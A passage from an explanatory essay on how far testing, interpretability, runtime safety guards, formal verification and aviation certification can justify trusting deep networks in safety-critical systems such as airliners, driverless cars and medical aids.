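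That duty depends on knowing which of the two is more reliable. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that this is seldom clear. A model may do better than doctors across a whole country but worse than them in one town or for one group of patients, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over another.

Under reliabilism, a system is also judged by how often it is right, while a buyer cares how bad its errors are. Durán credits Humphreys with pointing out that errors can be too rare to affect a system's statistics and still be serious. A surgeon who cures 90% of patients can be better than one who cures 80%, even if both sometimes fail, but an autopilot that lands safely 99.9% of the time would crash on average once in every thousand flights.

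### Even odds

The safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, show how quickly testing becomes inadequate as the tolerable failure rate falls. Airliners are the standard example. A failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely must be so improbable that nobody expects one in the working life of all the planes of that type. The planes of a modern type together make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one such failure in a billion hours.

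Suppose that a system has run for n hours without failing and that nobody knows anything else about it. Let λ be its unknown failure rate per hour. If the rate is constant, the chance of no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). Suppose also that every value of λ seemed equally plausible before the test. After it, high values are less plausible, and the probability density of λ is n × e^(−λn). To find the chance of m more hours without a failure, one averages e^(−λm) over this density:

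∫ n e^(−λn) × e^(−λm) dλ = n / (n + m), for λ from 0 to infinity

If m equals n, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The odds depend on what is assumed about the failure rate before the test. A common alternative gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance of another n hours without failure to 71%. But on either assumption, a test cannot justify much confidence about a period many times longer than the test.

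To get even odds of a billion hours without a failure, engineers would have to test for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running day and night, testing would take more than a century. The tests would also have to reproduce the conditions of real use in the right proportions, and the engineers would need a dependable way to recognise every failure.

### What 95% confidence is worth

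Airliners fly safely even though nobody tested them for 115,000 years. The even-odds calculation assumes that people know only a system's record, but aircraft engineers also know a great deal about their aircraft's design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider engineers who are 95% confident, before any testing, that a system contains no faults. After n hours without a failure, these engineers can expect another 10n hours without one.

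One can check this by assuming the worst about the other 5%. If the system has no faults, it never fails. If it has a fault, let λ be the rate at which the fault causes failures. The chance of m more hours without a failure, given that there were none in the first n, is

(0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λ(n + m))) / (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λn))

The worst fault has an intermediate λ, because a fault with a very high λ would have shown up in the test and one with a very low λ will probably not show up later either. When m is 10n, the worst fault causes a failure about once every 4n hours. It has a 78% chance of staying hidden during the test, but only a 7% chance of staying hidden through both the test and the next 10n hours. The numerator is then about 0.953 and the denominator about 0.989, so the engineers have at least a 96% chance of 10n more hours without a failure. Someone who knew only the record would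 have put that chance at 9%.

Testing contributes very little to the 96%. Before any testing, engineers who are 95% sure that a system has no faults are already at least 95% sure that it will survive any given period. If they were only 50% sure, the same test would guarantee only about a 60% chance of surviving another 10n hours. Most of the assurance in a critical system therefore comes from whatever justified the engineers' original confidence.

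Such confidence also makes the testing feasible. A new type of plane might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, when airlines own only a few. To cover that year, the engineers need 10,000 hours of tests, which one plane could complete in 14 months. The first year's flights then support a prediction about the second year, when there are more planes, and the process repeats. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to it when developers start from tests alone, but accepts it when they have good reason for their initial confidence. He adds that early passengers bear more risk than later ones.

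### Why a network cannot borrow the method

Aircraft engineers gain confidence in a system by examining its design. They write down what the system must do, show that the specification meets those requirements, and show that the program meets the specification. They also have to show that any part of the program that does not come from a requirement can do no harm. This method fails early for a deep network, because nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 instead of 0.52. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the understanding this method requires is currently infeasible for machine learning.

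Opacity is therefore a serious obstacle to assurance, even for a network that never fails a test. But removing it would not be enough, because understanding a system helps with assurance only if engineers find that its design works. The formula starts from confidence that a system has no faults, and a network that misreads 6% of X-rays has some. So does the short rule list that was wrong about a third of defendants, even though it is readable. Anyone who understands that list completely can be certain that it will fail.

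Brittleness undermines the other support, the assumption that the future will resemble the tests. Suppose a driving system has no failures in ordinary conditions but fails once every 1,000 hours in low sun on a wet road, conditions that make up 0.1% of its use. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.001, or one failure per million hours. If the test routes never included those conditions, a billion hours of testing would reveal no failures, and the calculation would give a failure rate about a thousand times too low.

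Conventional software can also have hidden faults of this kind, but its engineers can often work out from the design which conditions matter. A thermostat's program reads only the temperature, so nobody has to test it in different colours of light. Testers who cannot tell which features of an image a network uses cannot rule out conditions in this way. Opacity therefore makes brittleness a worse problem, because testers have to guess which conditions to test.

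Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they can assure in the usual way.

### Three hundred million miles

Driving requires less than aviation, because people are much worse at it than airliners are at flying. Americans die on the road at a rate of about one per 100 million miles. To find how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it is no worse, let r be its true rate of deaths per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). If this is 5% or less, then a fleet with that rate would rarely have such a clean record, and one can reject the rate with 95% confidence. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a clean record rules out every rate for which rn is 3 or more. The rates that remain are those with

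r < 3/n

To bring this limit down to one death per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars averaging 30 miles an hour, day and night, would cover that distance in about 14 months. The test is expensive, but a large company can do it.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times as safe would still have a 26% chance of at least one. A single death would not necessarily mean failure, but the fleet would then need about 470 million miles in total, with no second death, to support the same conclusion.

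Matching human drivers may not be enough for the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that about 3,200 people a year die on German roads and that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. They think it plausible that people will expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times as safe as human drivers. To demonstrate a factor of 100, the thousand cars would need to drive 30 billion miles without a death, which would take over a century. A factor of 1,000 would be a stricter target than the one for airliners.

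These distances also have to be the right miles. The human rate covers snow, country roads and drunk drivers, so 300 million miles in a sunny city would show only how the fleet performs there. (Some driverless fleets have by now driven far enough for such comparisons to be worth making.)

### What a record leaves out

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) examines whether a record of success can alone justify believing that a network is reliable. The successes of deep learning as a whole don't justify this belief, because researchers rarely publish their failed attempts and another network's success is not evidence about this one. A particular network's score on held-back examples is better evidence. But D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks with equally good scores can behave differently, and in many fields freak events are far more common than a bell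 curve would predict. Each kind of event is rare, but there are so many kinds that a system in long use will keep encountering new ones.

People trust many things without checking every output, and Duede compares networks with two of them, scientific instruments and human experts. A mercury thermometer is reliable because mercury expands in a known way as it warms, and a simulation is reliable because its programmers built it on a tested theory. A network has no such physical law behind it, and nobody knows what rules it has learned or where they stop working. A physicist who cannot follow a proof may still believe a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because someone can check the proof, whereas nobody can check an opaque network's reasons.

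Duede accepts that scientists can be entitled to rely on networks, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to work out, perhaps including experiments on the networks themselves. When people can verify each output independently, as mathematicians did with Claude's proof, opacity doesn't affect whether they should believe the output.

The example of aspirin suggests that Duede's standard for trusting a record of success is too strict in some cases. Doctors did not know how the drug worked or what its limits were, but trials still gave them good reason to prescribe it to patients like those in the trials. Duede's objection is much stronger when a claim concerns conditions that nobody sampled or failures too rare to appear in the sample.

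Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, questions whether a failure rate can ever come from data alone. More data will reduce errors that have a known statistical pattern, such as random measurement noise. Other errors come from a biased selection of cases or a model that does not fit the world, and estimating these requires further assumptions. Infinitely many models fit any amount of data but disagree about the next case. The calculations above assumed a constant failure rate and a test that resembled real use.

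Every science depends on such assumptions, so Scorzato's complaint about networks is a matter of degree. When a model has only a few assumptions, and they can be stated, people can judge whether each is reasonable. A deep network's assumptions include its architecture, training method and even random starting weights, and they are too complex for anyone to assess. The network's own estimate of its confidence can't replace that assessment, because networks tend to become *more* confident as inputs get further from the training data.

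Scorzato concludes that a plausible estimate of reliability requires a model people can interpret. But one of his own examples shows that an interpretable model can still fail where nobody expected. Physicists could state Newton's laws in a few lines, yet they tested them for more than two centuries before discovering that they do not always hold. The laws' simplicity did make it easier to work out their exact limits afterwards, and engineers still use the laws safely within those limits.

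### Right for the wrong reason

Some philosophers think that reliability is the wrong standard even when people can measure it. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct. Knowledge requires that one could not easily have been wrong. Someone who glances at a stopped clock showing 8:14, at exactly 8:14, has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not know the time, because the belief is true by luck.

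Vandenburgh's main example is a model that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers had taken most of the healthy and infected images from different collections, and the images in one collection showed more space above the patients' shoulders. The model learned to use that space in its diagnoses. Even if it were usually right at one hospital, a patient who stood slightly lower in front of the machine might have got a different answer. An accurate model can also be nearly useless. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time.

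Unlike a simple count of correct answers, a standard of knowledge explains why people care about shortcuts that have not yet caused errors. But a reliabilist can explain much of this concern too. A model that depends on the space above the shoulders is likely to fail when the hospital changes its X-ray procedure, so it is not reliable over what Durán would call an appropriate range of cases. Both views therefore support many of the same tests.

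They differ more clearly over purely statistical evidence. Vandenburgh recalls a standard puzzle in which a bus causes a crash in a city where one company, Blue Bus, runs 80% of the buses. Blaming Blue Bus would be right four times in five, but it seems wrong for a court to make the company pay on that evidence alone. The court needs something that connects the company to this crash, such as a witness.

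The puzzle has less force in medicine. Doctors routinely treat patients on statistical evidence, and a patient who takes a drug because it helps 80% of people has no complaint if it fails. Unlike the patient, a defendant has been accused of something, and the accusation requires evidence about their own case, which a model's record with other people does not provide. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that reliability may justify believing a model's output, but that some high-stakes uses also need a moral justification, which has to come from robust human processes around the model. So a record of success goes further towards justifying an AI surgeon than an AI judge, even if they make mistakes equally often.

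### A record that belongs to an older model

All these arguments depend on the system with the good record being the one people are about to use. But developers often update models to keep up with distribution shift, which can cause a problem Hatherley calls *update opacity*. In Hatherley's example, a doctor accepts a model's diagnosis of one patient. After an update, the model gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who is the same in every relevant respect. The doctor cannot tell whether the update corrected an old error or introduced a new one. The same problem can arise between two hospitals on the same day if each retrains its copy of the model on its own patients.

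An update can harm some patients even if it improves the model on average. One measure of this is the compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose a model diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, and an update raises this to 930 with a compatibility of 95%, meaning that the new version is still right about 855 of the original 900. It also corrects 75 old errors, but it is wrong about 45 patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly. Doctors who have learned when to rely on the old version will not expect these errors. Hatherley cites research in which updates sharply reduced the performance of people working with a model until they learned how the new version behaved.

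Testing the new version thoroughly would show that it is better overall, but not which cases have changed or why. Explaining its outputs would not help much either, because most explanation methods describe only the current version. Developers could aim for high compatibility, or tell users what has changed, though this is impractical for a system they update every other day.

Human experts change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing the reasons. Hatherley argues that model updates are different because a colleague can answer questions about a change of advice, and because minor changes to a model's training can alter its behaviour dramatically. An update can also affect millions of decisions at once, whereas a doctor who picks up a bad habit harms only their own patients.

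If a company replaces its driving software after 200 million miles, it cannot simply add the next 100 million to the total. It would need evidence that the new version is at least as safe in every respect that matters, and for an opaque network that evidence has to come mostly from more testing. A company that updates its cars every month might never complete 300 million miles with one version. Freezing the software would solve this problem, but it would delay repairs to known faults and leave the cars unprepared for changes in the world.

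### The failure rates that testing can reach

Bloomfield and Rushby sort assurance into four rough levels. The table applies the 3/n rule to each. The last column shows the result if 1,000 identical copies run continuously.

| Level of assurance | Tolerable failures | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Modest | 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
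| Strong | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340 years |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion hours | 3 trillion | 340,000 years |

Performance alone can support a claim of about one failure in 1,000 uses or hours, if the tests fairly sample the conditions of real use and somebody can recognise a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby call even this very demanding to do properly. Most medical decision aids fall in this range. Doctors misread far more than one scan in 1,000, so a trial of reasonable size can show whether a model does better. Hinton's surgeon, who fails one patient in ten, would be easy to test this way. A hospital would have to check for groups of patients that the trial hardly included, and repeat the check after each update.

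Performance alone might be enough to justify trust at one failure in a million hours, if a large fleet of identical systems runs unchanged for months in conditions that stay much the same. Human drivers have one fatal accident in roughly three million hours, so showing that a driverless car is as safe as a human is near this limit. Even here, Bloomfield and Rushby would add at least a modest analysis of the system to support the assumption that the future will resemble the tests, and a network's brittleness is a good reason to require that analysis.

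No feasible amount of testing can show that a system fails only once in a billion hours. That standard applies to airliners, and also to driverless cars if the public expects them to be hundreds of times as safe as human drivers. Anyone who wants to use a deep network under that standard needs a reason other than its record to expect it to be safe. Nobody yet understands deep networks well enough to provide that reason, so it has to come from a mathematical proof about what the network will do, or from other parts of the system that keep its mistakes from causing harm.

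## Guarding and verifying learned controllers

Control engineers often keep a machine safe by limiting what its controller can do, so that safety does not depend on the controller being right. Many argue that a network that steers a car can likewise stay opaque if a simpler component stops it from doing harm, or if somebody proves that its actions will stay within safe limits. Both methods require an exact definition of what counts as unsafe and a model of how the machine moves, but nobody needs to know why the network chose an action.

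Training alone does not provide this protection. Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the main ways to combine machine learning with control theory, lists the guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the machine as "none intrinsic".

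### A backup that takes over

One of the oldest runtime guards is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A Simplex system has two controllers and a switch between them. The main controller performs well, but nobody can vouch for it. The backup performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to assure in the usual way. If the main controller is a neural network, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

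1. The network proposes an action.
2. The switch calculates what state the machine would be in if it carried out the action until the next check.
3. The switch works out whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the action. If not, the backup takes over until the machine is well clear of danger.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and the backup can brake at 5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The car would cover about 2 metres in that time and reach 20.2 m/s, then need another 40.8 metres to stop, which makes 42.8 metres in total. If the lorry is 45 metres away, the switch allows the action. If the lorry is 42 metres away, the backup brakes immediately and the car stops 2 metres short of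 it.

The third step matters because, as Schoellig and colleagues explain, obeying a limit now does not guarantee that the machine can obey it later. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 metres from the lorry, has not hit it yet but is going too fast to stop in time. A guard therefore has to keep the machine in a set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely.

Simplex also needs a backup controller that can always take over safely. In a car, the backup can usually just stop the vehicle, but in an aircraft it has to keep flying. In 2001 Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

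### Barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the network's action completely. A guard based on a control barrier function can instead correct the action by as little as necessary. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The guard then allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. When the machine is far from the limit, h is large and can fall quickly. As the machine gets closer, h has to fall more slowly, and at the limit it cannot fall at all. A machine that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition therefore never crosses the limit.

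Suppose a robot moves along a line and must keep its position x below 10, so h = 10 − x. If it moves forward at speed v, h falls at the same rate, and the condition becomes v ≤ α(10 − x). At x = 9, with α = 0.5, the highest speed allowed is 0.5 m/s. If the network outputs 0.3 m/s, the guard changes nothing, but it cuts an output of 3 m/s to 0.5 m/s. It does so whether the 3 m/s came from an adversarial example, a fault in the training or a good reason that the engineers had not considered.

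If the network always proposed 3 m/s, the guard would first intervene at x = 4, where the limit is 0.5 × 6 = 3. From there the robot would slow down, covering about 39% of the remaining distance each second without ever reaching x = 10.

A larger α lets the robot move faster near the limit but leaves less time to react. With α = 2, the guard allows 2 m/s at x = 9. If it checks only once a second, a robot moving at that speed will be at 11 by the next check. Guards that act at intervals therefore use a version of the condition that keeps h from falling below zero between checks.

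Real machines are harder to guard because motors and brakes change a machine's speed only gradually. A robot that reaches x = 9 at 3 m/s cannot slow to 0.5 m/s instantly. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, note that most mechanical systems have this problem, and describe the usual solution, which is to apply the condition more than once. In the example, engineers would define a second function,

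ψ = dh/dt + αh = −v + 0.5(10 − x)

which is positive while the robot is below its permitted speed. They would then limit how fast ψ can fall, for instance by requiring dψ/dt ≥ −ψ. At x = 6 and v = 1, ψ is 1. If the robot accelerates at rate a, then dψ/dt is −a − 0.5, so a can be at most 0.5 m/s². The engineers also have to show that the brakes are strong enough to meet the condition wherever it calls for braking.

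Finding a suitable h is easy for a robot on a line, but Schoellig and colleagues say it is generally difficult for machines with nonlinear dynamics. Engineers can instead lay a grid over all the machine's possible states and work backwards from the unsafe ones to find every state from which the machine can still avoid them. This identifies almost the whole safe region, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. A predictive safety filter avoids the grid by planning, before each action, a route to a small region already known to be safe, but this requires much more computing while the machine is running.

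### When the model of the machine is wrong

All these guards depend on a correct model of how the machine responds. Suppose a wind pushes the robot forward at 0.8 m/s and the guard's model does not include wind. At x = 10 the guard forbids any forward speed, but the wind still carries the robot forward. The robot stops only at x = 11.6, where the guard commands a reverse speed of 0.8 m/s, which cancels the wind. The guard fails when conditions change, even though its one-line formula is easy to read.

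If the engineers know that the wind never exceeds 1 m/s, they can subtract 1 from the permitted speed. The robot then stays below 10 in any such wind, but on a calm day it cannot go faster than 8. Such caution may make a machine much less useful.

Pan and colleagues try to make the guard less restrictive by learning about the disturbance while the robot runs. A neural network predicts the difference between the model and the robot's actual motion. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses the network's recent errors to estimate how wrong its next prediction could be, and the guard allows for the worst disturbance within that margin. If the network predicted a wind of 0.8 m/s in the example, with a margin of 0.1, the guard would subtract 0.9 and the robot could get to 9.8.

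In a test of the guard, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. The guard corrected the quadrotor's actions 100 times a second and retrained the network twice a second. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and it assumes the machine's motion and the disturbance change smoothly, so a sudden enough gust could invalidate it.

### Proving limits on a network's output

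Verification proves a property of the network itself for every input in a stated region. Most verification programs calculate with the network's weights, though nobody has to know what the weights mean. Randomized smoothing instead certifies the result for a photograph by sampling a network's outputs.

Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons,

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

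Its output a + b sets a steering angle, and the engineers want to prove that the angle never exceeds 1.5 degrees. The quickest method is to pass ranges through the network. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores that a and b cannot both be positive. An exact method considers each case separately. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then b is 0. Otherwise, a is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the angle never exceeds 1.5 degrees.

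Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so the number of cases can double with every neuron. A network with 300 of them could have about 10⁹⁰ cases. The best-known early success of verification involved networks of this size, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its advice is to carry on or to turn left or right, gently or sharply. This advice originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in much less memory.

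In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a program that considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when the proof requires it. They used it on the ACAS Xu networks, whose inputs included the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. They proved that most of the networks would never give the all-clear when the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input for which one network broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Some proofs about a single network took more than a day.

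Verification programs are now much faster, and some can check image networks with millions of weights, though usually only for very small changes to a particular image. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop at which specialists discussed such methods. It reports that formal verification still has serious difficulty with large systems and often cannot deal with properties that depend on what an image means.

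### Following every possible journey

The ACAS Xu proofs concerned single pieces of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft respond. Reachability analysis accounts for this by tracking all the states the controlled machine could reach. It starts with a region containing every possible starting state. It bounds the network's actions over that region, uses a model of the machine to calculate a region containing every possible next state, and repeats. If no region contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that number of steps, and if a new region also lies entirely inside the earlier ones, the controller is safe indefinitely.

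The robot that must stay below 10 shows how little such a proof needs to know about a network. Suppose the network chooses a new speed once a second. A verification program has proved that, for every position from 0 to 8.2, the speed is within 0.1 m/s of 0.5 × (8 − x). After one second, the robot's position is

x + 0.5 × (8 − x) = 4 + 0.5x, plus or minus 0.1

Positions from 0 to 8.2 therefore lead to positions from 3.9 to 8.2. A robot that starts between 0 and 8.2 never leaves that range, so it never reaches 10. The proof uses only the limits on the network's speed, so it applies to any other network within the same limits.

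A Lyapunov certificate proves that a machine will settle near a target. Engineers look for a quantity, similar to energy, that falls at every step until the machine gets there. For this robot, the squared distance from position 8 works. Each step halves the distance, apart from an error of at most 0.1, so the distance keeps falling until it is no more than 0.2. Engineers can also use a barrier function as a certificate if they prove that the network's own actions obey the barrier condition in every safe state. The machine then needs no guard to enforce that limit. Another opaque network can generate the certificate, as long as a verification program checks it, just as Lean checked Claude's proof.

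### Repairing a controller that fails

If the proof fails, engineers can retrain the network, but that may introduce new faults. They can also block the action that led directly to the unsafe state, but this is often too late. A car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, ReachECO, that works backwards from the failure. It looks for a safe alternative to the last action, then to the one before it, and so on. When it finds one, it changes the controller only at that point and repeats the verification. It ends with either a controller it has proved safe or the answer "unknown".

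ReachECO works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take the same action throughout each cell. Kresse and colleagues used controllers made of small lookup tables, which they trained much like a neural network. They tested the method on three simulated systems.

In the first system, a car had to avoid hitting the car in front. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never cause a collision from the starting states it considered. This took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells. The repaired controllers also performed better, with their average reward rising from 2,434 to 3,861. When the researchers instead retrained ordinary networks with an existing method, none of these avoided every collision in tests. In the second system, a docking task, ReachECO repaired three controllers. For the one that had behaved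 unsafely most often, it changed 3,309 cells, or less than 0.001% of them.

The third system, another simulated car, shows how verification can add to testing. The original controller had done nothing unsafe in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis found that the car might reach an unsafe state after three steps. A thousand safe runs rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, so the controller could have had a rare fault. It could also have been safe, because the calculated regions were larger than the real ones and may have included unsafe states that the car could never reach. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and could then prove the modified controller safe.

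These proofs hold only if their assumptions do. The first assumes that the car in front never changes speed, so it does not apply if that car brakes. All three systems have few variables, and Kresse and colleagues call larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

### Guards that learn

When a machine's main sensor is a camera, there may be no formula for h, so some researchers train the guard as well. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) trained a network to estimate from images how safe each action is. If the estimate is too low, a second learned controller takes over. This is the safest controller the system has learned, but unlike the backup in Simplex, it comes with no proof that it is safe.

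Their method, ACoFi, compares each estimate with an updated one after the next image arrives. If the estimates have been too optimistic, it demands a wider safety margin. The margin depends on a setting s, which changes after every step:

new s = s + λ(q − e)

Here e is 1 if the last estimate was too optimistic by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose q, the share of such errors they will tolerate, and λ, which sets how fast s adjusts. With q = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers s by 0.04, which widens the margin, and any other estimate raises s by 0.01. These changes balance when one estimate in five is an error, so the long-run share of errors settles at 20%, even if conditions change.

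Huriot and colleagues tested the guard in two simulations. In the simpler one, a car had to steer past two obstacles. Without a guard, the car spent an average of 15 of about 600 steps in states that the learned estimate rated unsafe. The adaptive guard reduced this to zero. When the researchers randomly disturbed the car's speed and steering, the average was 17.8 steps without a guard, 3.4 with a fixed-margin guard and 2.4 with the adaptive guard. The car still reached its goal every time.

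The second simulation had more obstacles, some of them movable. The table gives averages for runs of 1,000 steps.

| Guard | Steps rated unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed margin | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, tolerating 20% errors | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, tolerating 10% errors | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive guard was much safer than the fixed one, with little additional downside, but every guard cut the number of goals the car reached by about 80% or more. The guarantee is also weak. It limits how often the estimates are wrong over a long period, but not how large the errors are or how close together they occur. It also doesn't directly limit the number of collisions, because it compares learned estimates with other learned estimates.

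*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) aims for a stronger guarantee that covers a whole sequence of actions. The robots plan with a learned model that predicts how the scene will change. To set a limit on the model's error, the researchers record its errors on n examples held back from training, rank them from smallest to largest and use one of the largest as the limit. If they want at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit at any point in 50 steps, they can allow a 0.1% chance at each step. The limit is then the error with rank 0.999 × (n + 1), rounded up. With fewer than 999 examples, this rank is higher than n, so the method gives no finite limit.

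By the same calculation, a chance of one in a billion per step would require about a billion examples. Conformal prediction therefore has the same difficulty that makes testing alone insufficient for very low failure rates.

The guarantee also assumes that errors during use follow the same pattern as the recorded ones. Nath and colleagues make this more plausible by recording varied examples and keeping the robot in situations that resemble them. They report better safety than earlier methods in tests that included real robots. New lighting or a worn camera could still change the errors, which would make the stated probability wrong. ACoFi's long-run average still holds when conditions change, but it is a much weaker guarantee.

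### What the guard cannot see

Every guard needs accurate measurements of the machine and its surroundings. Suppose the robot's sensor always reads 2 metres too low. When the robot is at 9 metres, the guard calculates its position as 7 metres and allows a speed of 1.5 m/s. The robot eventually approaches 12 metres instead of 10. If the engineers know how large the sensor's error can be, they can allow for it, as they did for the wind.

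They cannot do this when a camera misses a lorry altogether. The guard then receives an empty road as its input and allows full speed, so the car crashes even though the guard's calculation is correct. In the Autopilot crashes that Cummings describes, the system failed to detect objects directly ahead. If the guard and the controller rely on the same vision network, a mistake by that network can make both fail.

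Verifying the vision network would solve the problem, but nobody can define in pixels what a lorry looks like. Proofs about images therefore tend to cover only small changes to each pixel. Alur and colleagues point out that real disturbances come from rain, fog and objects that people have altered. They also note that when a system is in use, its monitor has no correct answers to check the system's outputs against.

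The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with a laser), because they can work well when a camera fails. Extra sensors help a great deal, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the camera misses 3% of obstacles, and radar and lidar miss 1% each. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only three obstacles in a million. But if one obstacle in 1,000 appears in rain so heavy that none of the sensors can detect it, the system would miss at least 1,000 in a million.

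Engineers can also use several layers of guards. In *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, Heydari Shahna (2025) combined a neural network with a conventional controller to drive a heavy wheeled machine, and used two safety layers with different levels of authority. In such a design, one layer could switch control to the conventional controller when the network performs badly, and the other could stop the machine.

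Engineers can also restrict the network to conditions where their assumptions hold. A delivery robot that never goes faster than walking pace on a private site needs a much simpler model of the world than a car in a city. But the system still has to notice, partly through perception, when conditions are no longer suitable, and the National Academies warn that engineers cannot fully check in advance whether it will.

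The engineers' defence is therefore most convincing when ordinary instruments can measure whatever makes a situation dangerous, such as the temperature in a reactor or the distance between two aircraft that broadcast their positions. It is weaker for a car that needs a learned vision system to detect a pedestrian, because even a simple guard would have to rely on that system's output.

### What aviation certifiers accept

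Aviation authorities grade each part of an aircraft's systems by how much harm its failure could do. The failure of a level A part could be catastrophic, while that of a level D part would have only minor effects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treat learned components. All three writers work for aerospace companies that want a single set of rules.

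At first, EASA will reportedly not accept applications with learned parts at level A or B. Engineers must also train the network before use, on examples with known answers. The FAA likewise wants to start with low-risk uses and networks that do not change after training.

Engineers normally check that their tests of aircraft software have exercised every part of the program, but this check does not work for neural networks because a single input exercises every neuron to some degree. EASA's guidance therefore asks for evidence about the training data, measurable limits on how much worse the network could perform on new data, and proof that small disturbances do not disrupt it. It also requires explanations that suit developers and pilots. Where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The FAA puts more emphasis on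 the finished network, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

The clearest American example is a small network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow it. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial at level D and agreed on what evidence would show that it met the rules. The network had to meet the same safety standard as conventional software. The pilot's ability to reject its advice is part of the protection, but EASA (2026) cautions that having a human "in the loop" is not enough without suitable training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

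The standards bodies SAE International, in the US, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing a joint standard for learned components in aircraft. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) listed June 2026 as the target publication date. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version would cover only levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on guidance for A or B.

In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance for more autonomous systems and invited comments until August (EASA 2026). The draft covers reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. The joint standard is further behind. The web page for the European half of its committee, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for a study of what the standard would need to add for reinforcement learning. Many of the controllers that guards and proofs are meant to make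 safe use reinforcement learning, and the study would have to come before any agreed standard for them.

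## What the records from driving and medicine show

Aviation authorities have so far kept learned components out of critical jobs, but American road regulators have been more permissive. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has carried the public in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Medical researchers have also tested AI with real patients, and in one trial radiologists used it to read the mammograms of tens of thousands of women. Records like these are good evidence about average performance, but most are too short to reveal rare failures.

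### Waymo's 271 million miles

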